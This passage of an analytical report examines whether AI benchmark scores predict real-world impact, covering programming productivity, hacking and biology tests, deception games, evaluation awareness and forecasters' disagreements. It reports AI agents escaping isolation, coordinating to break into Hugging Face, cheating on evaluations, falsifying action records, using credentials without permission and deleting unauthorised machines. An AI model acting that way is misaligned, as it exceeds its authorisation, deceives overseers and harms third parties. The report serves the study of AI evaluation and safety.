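The incoming work has a weight of 0.75 and human effort 0.25, and the exponents reflect how poorly one can replace the other. If the incoming work doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises by about 43%. However much the incoming work grows, output rises by no more than about 59%, because human effort limits it.

The same formula then applies to the next stage. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so x is 3.28 and the formula predicts a 54% increase in files changed. The measured increase was 51%. After five stages, the formula predicts a 9% increase in releases, and the measured increase was 10%. This fit is limited evidence for the model, because Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to match these data, and they call the model highly stylised.

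The model fits less well for agents, which raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than the model predicts. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also take over some of the later stages. If that continues, the bottleneck will move and more of the gain will reach users. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises companies to find where people spend too much time and apply AI there.

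Slow adoption is a weaker explanation in programming than elsewhere, since over 70% of developers reported using AI daily in 2026 in surveys cited by He and colleagues. But adoption involves more than having a tool. The large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where companies also reorganised their work and taught people new skills. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, then kept growing as they used it more.

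Outside programming, slow adoption may matter more. Sun and colleagues argue that progress speeds up once a field has a widely used test with checkable answers, and that companies often start using the technology soon afterwards. If they are right, benchmarks partly cause the impact they are supposed to predict, and fields such as law and manufacturing may lag because they lack such tests. Programming supports the claim that these tests speed up progress, but it also shows that heavy use doesn't by itself produce a matching increase in finished products.

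### An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks

Suppose an office has 100 tasks that each take an employee one hour, and an agent does 60 of them correctly. The office might expect to save 60 hours, but checking the agent's work and repairing its mistakes can use up most of that time.

The employee spends 6 minutes explaining each task to the agent (10 hours in total) and 15 minutes checking each result (25 hours). The employee catches 36 of the 40 failures and redoes those tasks in 36 hours. The other four failures reach customers and take 3 hours each to fix (12 hours). The total is 83 hours, so the agent saves 17 hours instead of 60.

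The table shows how the saving changes with the agent's success rate. In the last column, the employee doesn't check anything, and every failure takes 3 hours to fix later.

| Agent's success rate | Hours saved with checking | Hours saved without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −7 | −90 |
| 60% | 17 | −30 |
| 80% | 41 | 30 |
| 95% | 59 | 75 |

With these numbers, the agent wastes time if its success rate is below about 46%, and the office does better without checking once the rate passes about 86%. An improvement from 80% to 95% can therefore change how the office works, because the employee can stop checking every result. Hong and colleagues expect a similar change as agents pass the quality threshold on more of Epoch's tasks.

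That point depends on how much time an undetected mistake wastes. If each one wasted 30 hours instead of 3, an office using an agent with a 95% success rate would lose 60 hours without checking. An office that dropped its checks because the benchmark score looked high could then lose more time than it had ever saved. The example also assumes that failed work is useless. If the employee needed only half an hour to repair each failure the check caught, the 60% agent would save 35 hours, so an agent with a low pass rate can still be useful.

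This could help explain why the developers in METR's study were slower with AI in early 2025, while the company in He and colleagues' study later gained from it. Better models fail less often, and the company also handed much of the checking to AI, although Brand and Burnham expected workers to do more of it. This saves time now but could cause problems later if the AI reviewers miss serious faults.

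### How well did the scores predict these outcomes?

The field studies provide little evidence about how models rank in actual work, because most compare people with and without AI instead of comparing models. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 199% among developers who adopted Claude Code, 94% among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex and 43% among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent. But the three groups may have differed in skill, so the figures don't show which tool is best.

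METR's merge study suggests that a model can score well on a benchmark despite an important weakness. GPT-5 passed 61 of the study's 95 SWE-bench tasks, and Claude Opus 4 passed 60. On average, the maintainers' scores were 24.2 points lower than the benchmark scores for all five models and 20.6 points lower for the four Claude models, which implies a gap of about 39 points for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore scored about 10 points above the Claude average on the benchmark but roughly 7 points below it with the maintainers, mainly because they disliked the quality of its code. Four reviewers and 95 small tasks are too few to settle how the models rank in general, but the difference would have mattered to a company choosing between them.

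The scores were much worse at predicting absolute performance. About half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests would have failed human review, even after METR's adjustment. Forecasters can't correct for this with a fixed discount, because the gap between passing the tests and passing review was nearly twice as large for GPT-5 as for the Claude models. No single conversion from benchmark scores to "productivity" would work either, because agents doubled developers' commits on GitHub but increased their releases by only a fifth.

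The studies disagree about how soon a better model changes people's work. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on their commits levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Developers who had adopted autocomplete in 2022, when its underlying model didn't change, showed no such rise. This suggests that better models can affect programmers' work within weeks.

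He and colleagues found instead that output grew with each developer's accumulated use of AI. In the analysis that follows developers month by month, output reached about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and twice its earlier level after nine. Practice and better models may both have helped, and the failed check with the fake release shows that the company's data can't be used to separate their effects. Demirer and colleagues' comparison is better designed to separate them, but their data end in December 2025, so they include only about a month of Opus 4.5.

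Real work may also be improving more slowly than the scores, but METR's study is too small to show this. METR estimated that maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than SWE-bench scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

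### Could games face the same test?

None of these studies compared field outcomes with scores in a game. The closest is Andon Labs' comparison of simulated and real shops, but it involved very few businesses and different models in each setting. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, after METR had collected its patches and near the end of the period covered by He and colleagues' data, so neither study could have used it from the start.

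Games are also harder to test in this way. METR could send an agent's patch to the people who would have used it and ask whether they wanted it. Nobody would use the solution to a game, so a researcher has to compare many models' game scores with their results in separate real work. A good start would be to repeat METR's merge study with a few dozen current models and check whether ARC-AGI-3 or a programming benchmark better predicts which models' patches the maintainers accept.

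## Which kind of test gave better warning of dangerous capabilities?

METR could ask software maintainers whether they would accept an agent's patch, but nobody can responsibly let an agent attack a hospital to see whether it succeeds. Every test of a dangerous ability therefore simulates part of the real task. Even Open Philanthropy, which wanted tests close to real work, accepted some simulation for safety.

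In hacking, simulated attacks on whole networks have given better warning than short puzzles. But neither kind of test indicated that agents would break into real companies during testing, as they did in July 2026. In biology, high scores on tests of expert knowledge suggested more danger than researchers found when they put novices in a laboratory.

### From puzzles to a simulated network

The most common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag puzzle, borrowed from contests between security specialists. The designers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the player must retrieve it. This takes professional skills, but the set-up is like a game because the target is small, nobody is defending it, and it usually has a planted weakness.

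The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models on such puzzles since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, completed them in 73% of its attempts.

The puzzles did give warning of how fast hacking ability was growing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). But the puzzles are becoming too easy to measure further progress. Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt, even under a tight limit on how much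 text it could process. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can complete.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an equally fast change in results on puzzles from the research organisation RAND. People who had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 almost never solved the harder puzzles, and AI gave them no statistically significant advantage. In April 2026, agents running in Claude Code solved all the puzzles in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The models were newer and acted for themselves instead of advising a person, so we can't tell from the retest which change mattered more.

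AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test longer attacks. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, a task AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Because AISI counts the steps each model completes, it could see models making progress before any of them finished.

| Model | Results reported | Complete attacks | Average steps |
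|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 2 or 3 of 10 (reports differ) | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7 of 10 | – |

With only ten attempts, a difference as large as three against six would arise by chance more than a third of the time even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. But the newer version was also the first model to finish AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

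The simulated networks measure something that the puzzles miss. AISI found that one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the puzzles but only as well as Opus 4.5, a model three months older, on the networks. A government that looked only at the puzzles would have underestimated how far open-weight models trailed the leading ones.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help, according to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Within months, Mythos Preview completed its first simulated attacks. Nobody could have predicted this from puzzle scores alone, because no puzzle requires an agent to keep track of a long attack.

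The step counts don't give a success rate against a real company. AISI's networks have no active defenders, and an agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, but on a real network a failed attempt might alert the defenders and ruin later ones. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to. AISI wants future tests to include defenders who respond, as do Sperisen and colleagues.

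### What the scores missed in July 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability as "High" but below "Critical", the top level in the company's safety rules. Sol solved 96.7% of OpenAI's puzzles, which were chosen because an earlier model usually failed them. OpenAI also gave it the more realistic task of looking for unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software. Over several days, Sol found credible leads but didn't produce a complete working attack, which was OpenAI's main evidence against a Critical rating.

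Two days later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They reached dozens of its servers, obtained some private data, and also compromised OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model about the size of Sol, although Sol agents took part. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep the models off the internet.

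This doesn't prove that Sol's rating was wrong. A different model was mainly responsible, and Hugging Face may have been an easier target than the software in OpenAI's test. More importantly, evaluators had scored agents working separately. In July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. RAND had seen one model use progress that another model had left behind on a target, but a single agent's score can't show what hundreds of agents can do by sharing discoveries.

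These numbers come from Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Ajeya Cotra led Open Philanthropy's 2023 request for more realistic benchmarks and was one of the incident's independent investigators. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and were looking for the answers to their tasks, but the agents already had a way to work out the answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the break-in couldn't have improved their scores.

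Capability scores measure what an agent can do when asked, but the harm in July depended on what agents would do without being asked. Most of the earlier evidence about this unprompted behavior was not in the headline scores.

Some of the warning came from a failed measurement. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, but the model had cheated on so many tasks that little usable data remained. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR rejected this number as a measure of Sol's ability. The cheating was more informative about the risk of an agent breaking out of a test than a precise time horizon would have been.

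OpenAI's most realistic test gave the most direct warning. The company had Sol take over partway through recorded sessions of its staff working with coding agents, then used a monitor to classify what Sol did. Sol rarely took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, but it did so more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found a similar increase when it monitored Sol's actual use inside the company. In one case, Sol couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had authorised it to delete, so it wiped three others instead. In another, it used login credentials without the user's permission. These findings showed that agents might exceed their instructions, but not that hundreds of them would do so together.

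In late May, an OpenAI team had also noticed the behaviour itself, with agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs, a failure that a better benchmark wouldn't have fixed.

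Games had given a general warning much earlier. OpenAI compares the cheating with a well-known experiment from about a decade ago, in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The experiment showed that an agent may pursue its score at the expense of the task, but not when such an agent would be able to harm a real company.

The danger also depends heavily on the harness. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised the systems around it during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. The behaviour in July is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary customers will see, but a test under ordinary conditions would have greatly understated the danger inside the laboratory.

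Two more incidents show that realistic tests carry risks. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI found 19 events in which agents acted outside a simulated network during tests that began on 25 July. Two involved Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could work more like real attackers, but it hadn't told them clearly how they could use it. At Irregular, a security company, a test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The agents were supposed to be offline, but someone had configured the test wrongly, and a model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

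### Biology questions and laboratory work

Tests of biological knowledge can be entirely professional in content. One that OpenAI uses has 350 questions written by virologists with doctorates, each about an experiment that has gone wrong. The model has to pick every true statement from a list and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%. But as in GDPval, someone has already identified the problem and gathered the facts, and the list also includes the possible explanations.

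Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps people in a laboratory. They randomly assigned half of 153 people with little experience to use leading models as well as the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

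The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

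Models of the same generation helped novices far more with tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology problems as novices without it. On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, novices with AI beat the experts. The two studies used different people and tasks, so comparing 4.16 with 1.4 doesn't measure the gap exactly. But the results suggest that AI in 2025 was much better at helping novices answer questions than at helping them do the work.

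Manual skill explains part of this. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because they needed to see how to do things. But the models also made mistakes unrelated to dexterity, such as recommending the wrong materials. Novices may also have asked poor questions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

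Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports a more worrying finding from AISI's research, that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This is compatible with the trial, since many people could write a workable plan and still fail to carry it out. But AISI also reports that novices with AI can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, which is harder to reconcile with the trial's main result.

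The trial's conclusion may already be out of date. RAND's hacking study also found no significant benefit from the models of mid-2025, but agents easily solved the same puzzles the next spring. Results in biology may change more slowly, because a software agent can't handle a pipette, but more accurate advice would have helped the participants who ordered the wrong materials. Realistic trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it the following February, after developers had released stronger models.

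A developer deciding on safeguards can't always wait that long. OpenAI treats the GPT-5.6 models as "High" risk in biology as a precaution, based mostly on written tests, and says that laboratory studies may change its mind. That is reasonable if a missed danger would do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards. In that case, written tests can be useful even if they often give warning too early.

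### Lying within the rules

Games are a natural way to test deception, because researchers can reward a model for lying without anyone getting hurt. Hoodwinked, a text game from 2023, is much like Werewolf, except that the players also try to escape from a house while one of them secretly kills the others. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances in private and can break any promise. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of the regular human players in an online Diplomacy league.

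These results show that an AI system can mislead people, form alliances and notice when its partners' interests diverge from its own. These skills would be useful to an agent trying to defraud someone or escape supervision.

The usual objection is that deceiving an opponent within a game's rules reveals little about conduct outside them. A poker player who bluffs well isn't especially likely to cheat on her taxes. A model playing the killer in Hoodwinked is instructed to win and can hardly do so without lying, so when it lies it is following instructions. The game measures whether the model can deceive, but forecasting harm also requires knowing whether it would deceive people outside the game.

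A game can get closer to that if the model has a reason to lie but is told to be honest. Cicero is a partial example, because Meta trained it to be largely honest with other players. Researchers who read its messages still found that it had agreed with one player to trick another and then promised to protect the victim. But betrayal is an accepted part of Diplomacy, so even this is weak evidence of how such a system would treat a customer.

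Ordinary work can provide more direct evidence of dangerous capabilities than games can. OpenAI found that Sol had edited a research draft to say that Sol had computed and verified an equation, when it knew it hadn't. Nobody had asked it to deceive anyone, and a colleague might have relied on the claim.

Games with many players may be more useful for studying how agents influence one another, which ordinary work tests rarely cover. During the July attack, one agent hesitated because it recognised that its next action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted an approval. Others read the same messages and refused to join. Researchers could use a game to study safely how often agents obey a stranger's orders, but they would still have to check whether the agents that resist in the game also resist at work.

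### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort the results. A model may behave well because it suspects it is being watched, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also act carelessly because it treats nothing in the test as real, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. If it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills, its low score doesn't show that it lacks them.

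OpenAI measures a broader behavior it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. A second model checks the first one's private reasoning for signs of this. OpenAI treats a test with obvious metagaming much like a contaminated one, because in both cases the result may not reflect what the test was meant to measure.

Games are very prone to this problem because they are obviously artificial. Models can recognise realistic tests too, for example from an invented company or a task that can't be done. OpenAI found a lot of metagaming in Sol's attempts at impossible programming tasks, but very little in the simulations it built from real conversations and coding work. This favours tests made from actual use. The simulated coding records were hard, but not impossible, to tell from real ones. When a model had to pick the real record from a pair,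 it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The method detects only what a model writes down. OpenAI warns that such reasoning may stop appearing in readable form as training continues, even if it still affects what the model does. Sol was also somewhat better than GPT-5.5 at controlling its written reasoning when told to. When that reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol succeeded only 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

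In July, the agents knew that they were in a test. Some had read the benchmark's paper, and many reasoned at length about its scorer. The difficulty of the test probably made this worse. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Designers include very hard tasks so that a benchmark won't saturate, but an agent that can't solve a task and doesn't give up may start looking for a way around it.

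The agents also falsified records of their actions to fool an automated scorer, which made those records less reliable for human investigators. Cotra reports that about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied contained such falsifications.

In the incident at Irregular, a model apparently made the opposite mistake and took a real website for a simulated one. More convincing simulations could make that mistake more common, because a model that has encountered many fake companies has some reason to assume the next one is fake too. Evaluators therefore need to monitor agents during a test as well as score the result. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but that monitoring wasn't running on those tests.

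## Why do skeptics and proponents read the same scores differently?

People can predict the same benchmark scores and still disagree about AI's impact because they interpret the scores differently. The Forecasting Research Institute found this among people who spent weeks debating the risk from AI. Public reactions to ARC-AGI-3, RLI and GDPval follow a similar pattern. More realistic tests have made the dispute more specific, but they haven't brought the agreement Open Philanthropy hoped for in 2023.

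### Forecasters who couldn't persuade one another

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They competed in teams for money, and the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to similar answers, but the two groups still disagreed about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

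The two groups were closer on near-term progress, but both underestimated it. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
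| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This difference is larger than Open Philanthropy's summary of the tournament suggests, but the summary compared the most and least worried participants, and some of the experts weren't worried. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy also barely correlated with their views on long-term risks, so the results so far don't show whose view of 2100 to trust.

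Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, suggested that many tournament participants had not encountered the arguments for AI risk before. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration" between 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. In regular video calls, participants had to summarise each other's views.

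By the end, both sides could state the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had barely changed. The skeptics' median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (extinction or a near-permanent collapse) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the growing attention to AI from governments and the public.

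### Which evidence would have moved them?

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their minds about the long-term risk. The table shows each group's median estimate of how likely each event was, followed by its median forecast of catastrophe if the event happened and if it didn't.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens / if not |
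|---|---|---|---|---|
| A milestone in AI coding | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| US growth averages over 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change theirs | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

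Both groups thought the coding milestone in the first row was likely, but it considerably changed the concerned group's forecast and didn't change the skeptics'. Faster economic growth didn't change either group's forecast. A finding that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown was one of the best cruxes, but on average it would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

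Part of the difference follows from arithmetic. A person's current forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can therefore give at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that raises their forecast to 1%. A skeptic this confident will consider almost any strong evidence against their view unlikely.

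People can also interpret the same question differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may imagine a harmless case that only technically counts. If the answer is yes, each will update their beliefs based on a different event.

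The study is limited evidence about work and games. It had 22 participants, the organisers chose them because they disagreed, and the main question was about catastrophe. A person could expect agents to replace half of all office workers and still think extinction very unlikely.

### Two observers and two scores

Suppose Nora, a skeptic, sees a 10% chance that AI agents will have a large economic impact within five years, and Tom, a proponent, sees a 60% chance. A new agent then scores over 90% on a set of unfamiliar games and passes 40% of a set of freelance projects.

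Under Bayes' rule, each observer multiplies their odds of a large impact by the likelihood ratio of the new result. This ratio is the probability of the result if a large impact is coming, divided by the probability of the same result if no large impact is coming.

| Result | Observer | Probability if large impact is coming | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High game score | Nora | 80% | 80% | 1 |
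| High game score | Tom | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| High work score | Both | 80% | 10% | 8 |

Nora thinks developers will learn to beat any popular puzzle, whether or not their agents are useful. Tom thinks that only an agent that learns quickly could do well, and that such an agent would soon be useful at work. After the game score, Nora's odds stay at 1 to 9, or 10%, while Tom's rise from 1.5 to 1, or 60%, to 6 to 1, or 86%. Both reasoned correctly from the same score, yet they disagree more than before.

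| Evidence | Nora | Tom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| High game score | 10% | 86% | 76 points |
| High game score and high work score | 47% | 98% | 51 points |
| The same, plus a second high work score from another field | 88% | 99.7% | 12 points |
| High game score and low work score | 2% | 57% | 55 points |
| High game score and high work score, but Nora distrusts the work test | 18% | 98% | 80 points |

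The work score brings the two closer together because they agree on how likely that score would be with and without a large impact. With enough such results, their starting points would hardly matter. In the last row, Nora thinks the freelance projects are so tidy that agents would have a 40% chance of scoring this well even without a large impact. Her likelihood ratio therefore falls from 8 to 2, and the work score leaves the two further apart than the game score did.

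A realistic task therefore helps only if both sides agree on what its score would mean, preferably before they see the score. The example also treats the two results as independent, but the same advance in reasoning may raise both scores, so the second result should count for less than a full factor of 8.

### Near-zero scores in March 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%. François Chollet saw this as evidence of a missing ability. According to The Decoder, he argued that a general intelligence should be able to solve any new task by itself, and that if ordinary people can do so without instructions, AGI shouldn't need prompts written for the task.

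Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described one of the failures behind these scores in an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. Models sometimes mistook the game for a familiar one, such as Pac-Man, and couldn't correct the mistake. His description is better evidence of a missing ability than the score alone, because it shows what went wrong.

Critics such as momom2 blamed the scoring instead, but its squared penalty explains little of the low scores. The case against the test conditions was stronger, because changing two memory settings later tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Sol still reached only 38.3% on the public games, so the conditions explain only part of the low scores.

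Researchers also disagree about which ability was missing. The Decoder concluded that seeing the game wasn't the problem, because one custom harness had succeeded. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, published in November, argues that performance depends mainly on perception rather than planning.

Chollet said the only two positions were that AGI is possible and will eventually solve the benchmark, or that AI is just an automation tool that will always need human help with each new task. This leaves out a view that matters for the economy, that companies could pay to prepare agents for each common type of work. Someone who expects impact to come this way could accept everything Chollet said about the March scores and still predict a large impact.

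### How people read Astra's result

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Semafor reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in the scores would be real progress towards AGI. GPT-6 Astra brought that improvement in September. OpenAI announced that its model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and its president, Greg Brockman, hailed a "new era of artificial general intelligence", as The Algorithmic Bridge reported. The announcement also quoted Kamradt as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But his colleague Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

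Kamradt and Knoop can both be right. If any AGI could solve these games, then a low score rules out AGI, but a lesser system might also score high. How much a high score should change someone's mind depends on how often lesser systems would do as well. If half of them would, Astra's score only doubles the odds that it is AGI.

By late November, near-perfect scores were common among the leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, though it doesn't name the harness for each score. Fable 5.2 scored slightly lower than Astra, which got 99.9%, but passed about twice as many freelance projects as Astra did, according to Anthropic's figures. This supports Nora's view that a high score on the games is weak evidence about useful work.

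Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and prominent critic of AI hype, read Astra's result in a third way. In a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance" and called the result "extraordinarily vindicating". He had argued for almost a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules. Marcus therefore took the result as evidence about a different question, how to build capable AI. Researchers who favour training large neural networks could also cite the result as support for their approach, because Astra developed its notation itself.

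Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang never defined the term but accuses Marcus of changing the standard from a definition of AGI he had helped write to ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence.

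Both complaints are about the missing step in the Bayesian example, which is to state in advance what each side expects to see. Huang's post leaves this out, and so does a standard that changes after the result. Chollet did better because he had said beforehand what rapid progress would mean, and ARC Prize's cautious praise was consistent with that.

### The same freelance projects, two forecasts

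People can also read RLI scores in opposite ways. The Center for AI Safety titled its report on Claude Fable 5's 15.8% score "A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation". A skeptic can reply that the best agent still failed 202 of 240 projects.

Skeptics and proponents may be making different assumptions about how scores grow. The top score has risen from 2.5% at launch to 15.8%. If it gains another 13.3 points over a period of the same length, it will reach 29%. But if the odds of passing a project multiply by about 7.3 again, as they did over the first period, the score will reach 58%. The second assumption gives an S-shaped curve like the one used in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

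Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 only five months after Fable 5. If independent evaluators confirm it, scores have risen much faster than the straight-line forecast predicted. But part of the earlier rise came from better test conditions, so neither calculation measures progress in the models alone.

Even if a forecast of the score is correct, the consequences of that score are uncertain. Hinchcliffe called his article on the new figures "The Looming Labor Cliff", which assumes that people will lose work as agents pass more projects. This may be true for logo designers who sell single projects, but it is less obvious for employees, whose employers may ask for more work instead of cutting jobs.

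The dispute about GDPval is more about what a job consists of. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% win-or-tie rate looks like parity with experts, or better. Concluding from this that AI can nearly do the experts' jobs assumes that a job is a collection of separate tasks, each with its files and instructions ready. Brand and Burnham disagree with that assumption, and Epoch's own trial supports them, because its staff would have rejected or sent back all of the agents' scored work.

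Skeptics who cite such failures often assume that companies will keep organising work as they do now. A company could instead have one person define tasks for many agents and check the results. Agents might then reduce the number of people the company needs, even if they can't do anyone's whole job.

### When the scores aren't the same

Sometimes the two sides are looking at different scores. OpenAI described Astra as a "step change in professional work" and reported that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Artificial Analysis's version of that test, the scores were 69% and 60%, a much smaller improvement. Astra also did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA. The results table in OpenAI's announcement doesn't include GDPval, which OpenAI created, or RLI.

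Much of the apparent rise in scores on Agents' Last Exam isn't progress. Sun and colleagues reported a best score of 24.0%, and OpenAI lists Astra at 59.3%. But OpenAI also lists Fable 5 at 48.7%, while Sun and colleagues measured it at 22.0%, so the test conditions or scoring must differ.

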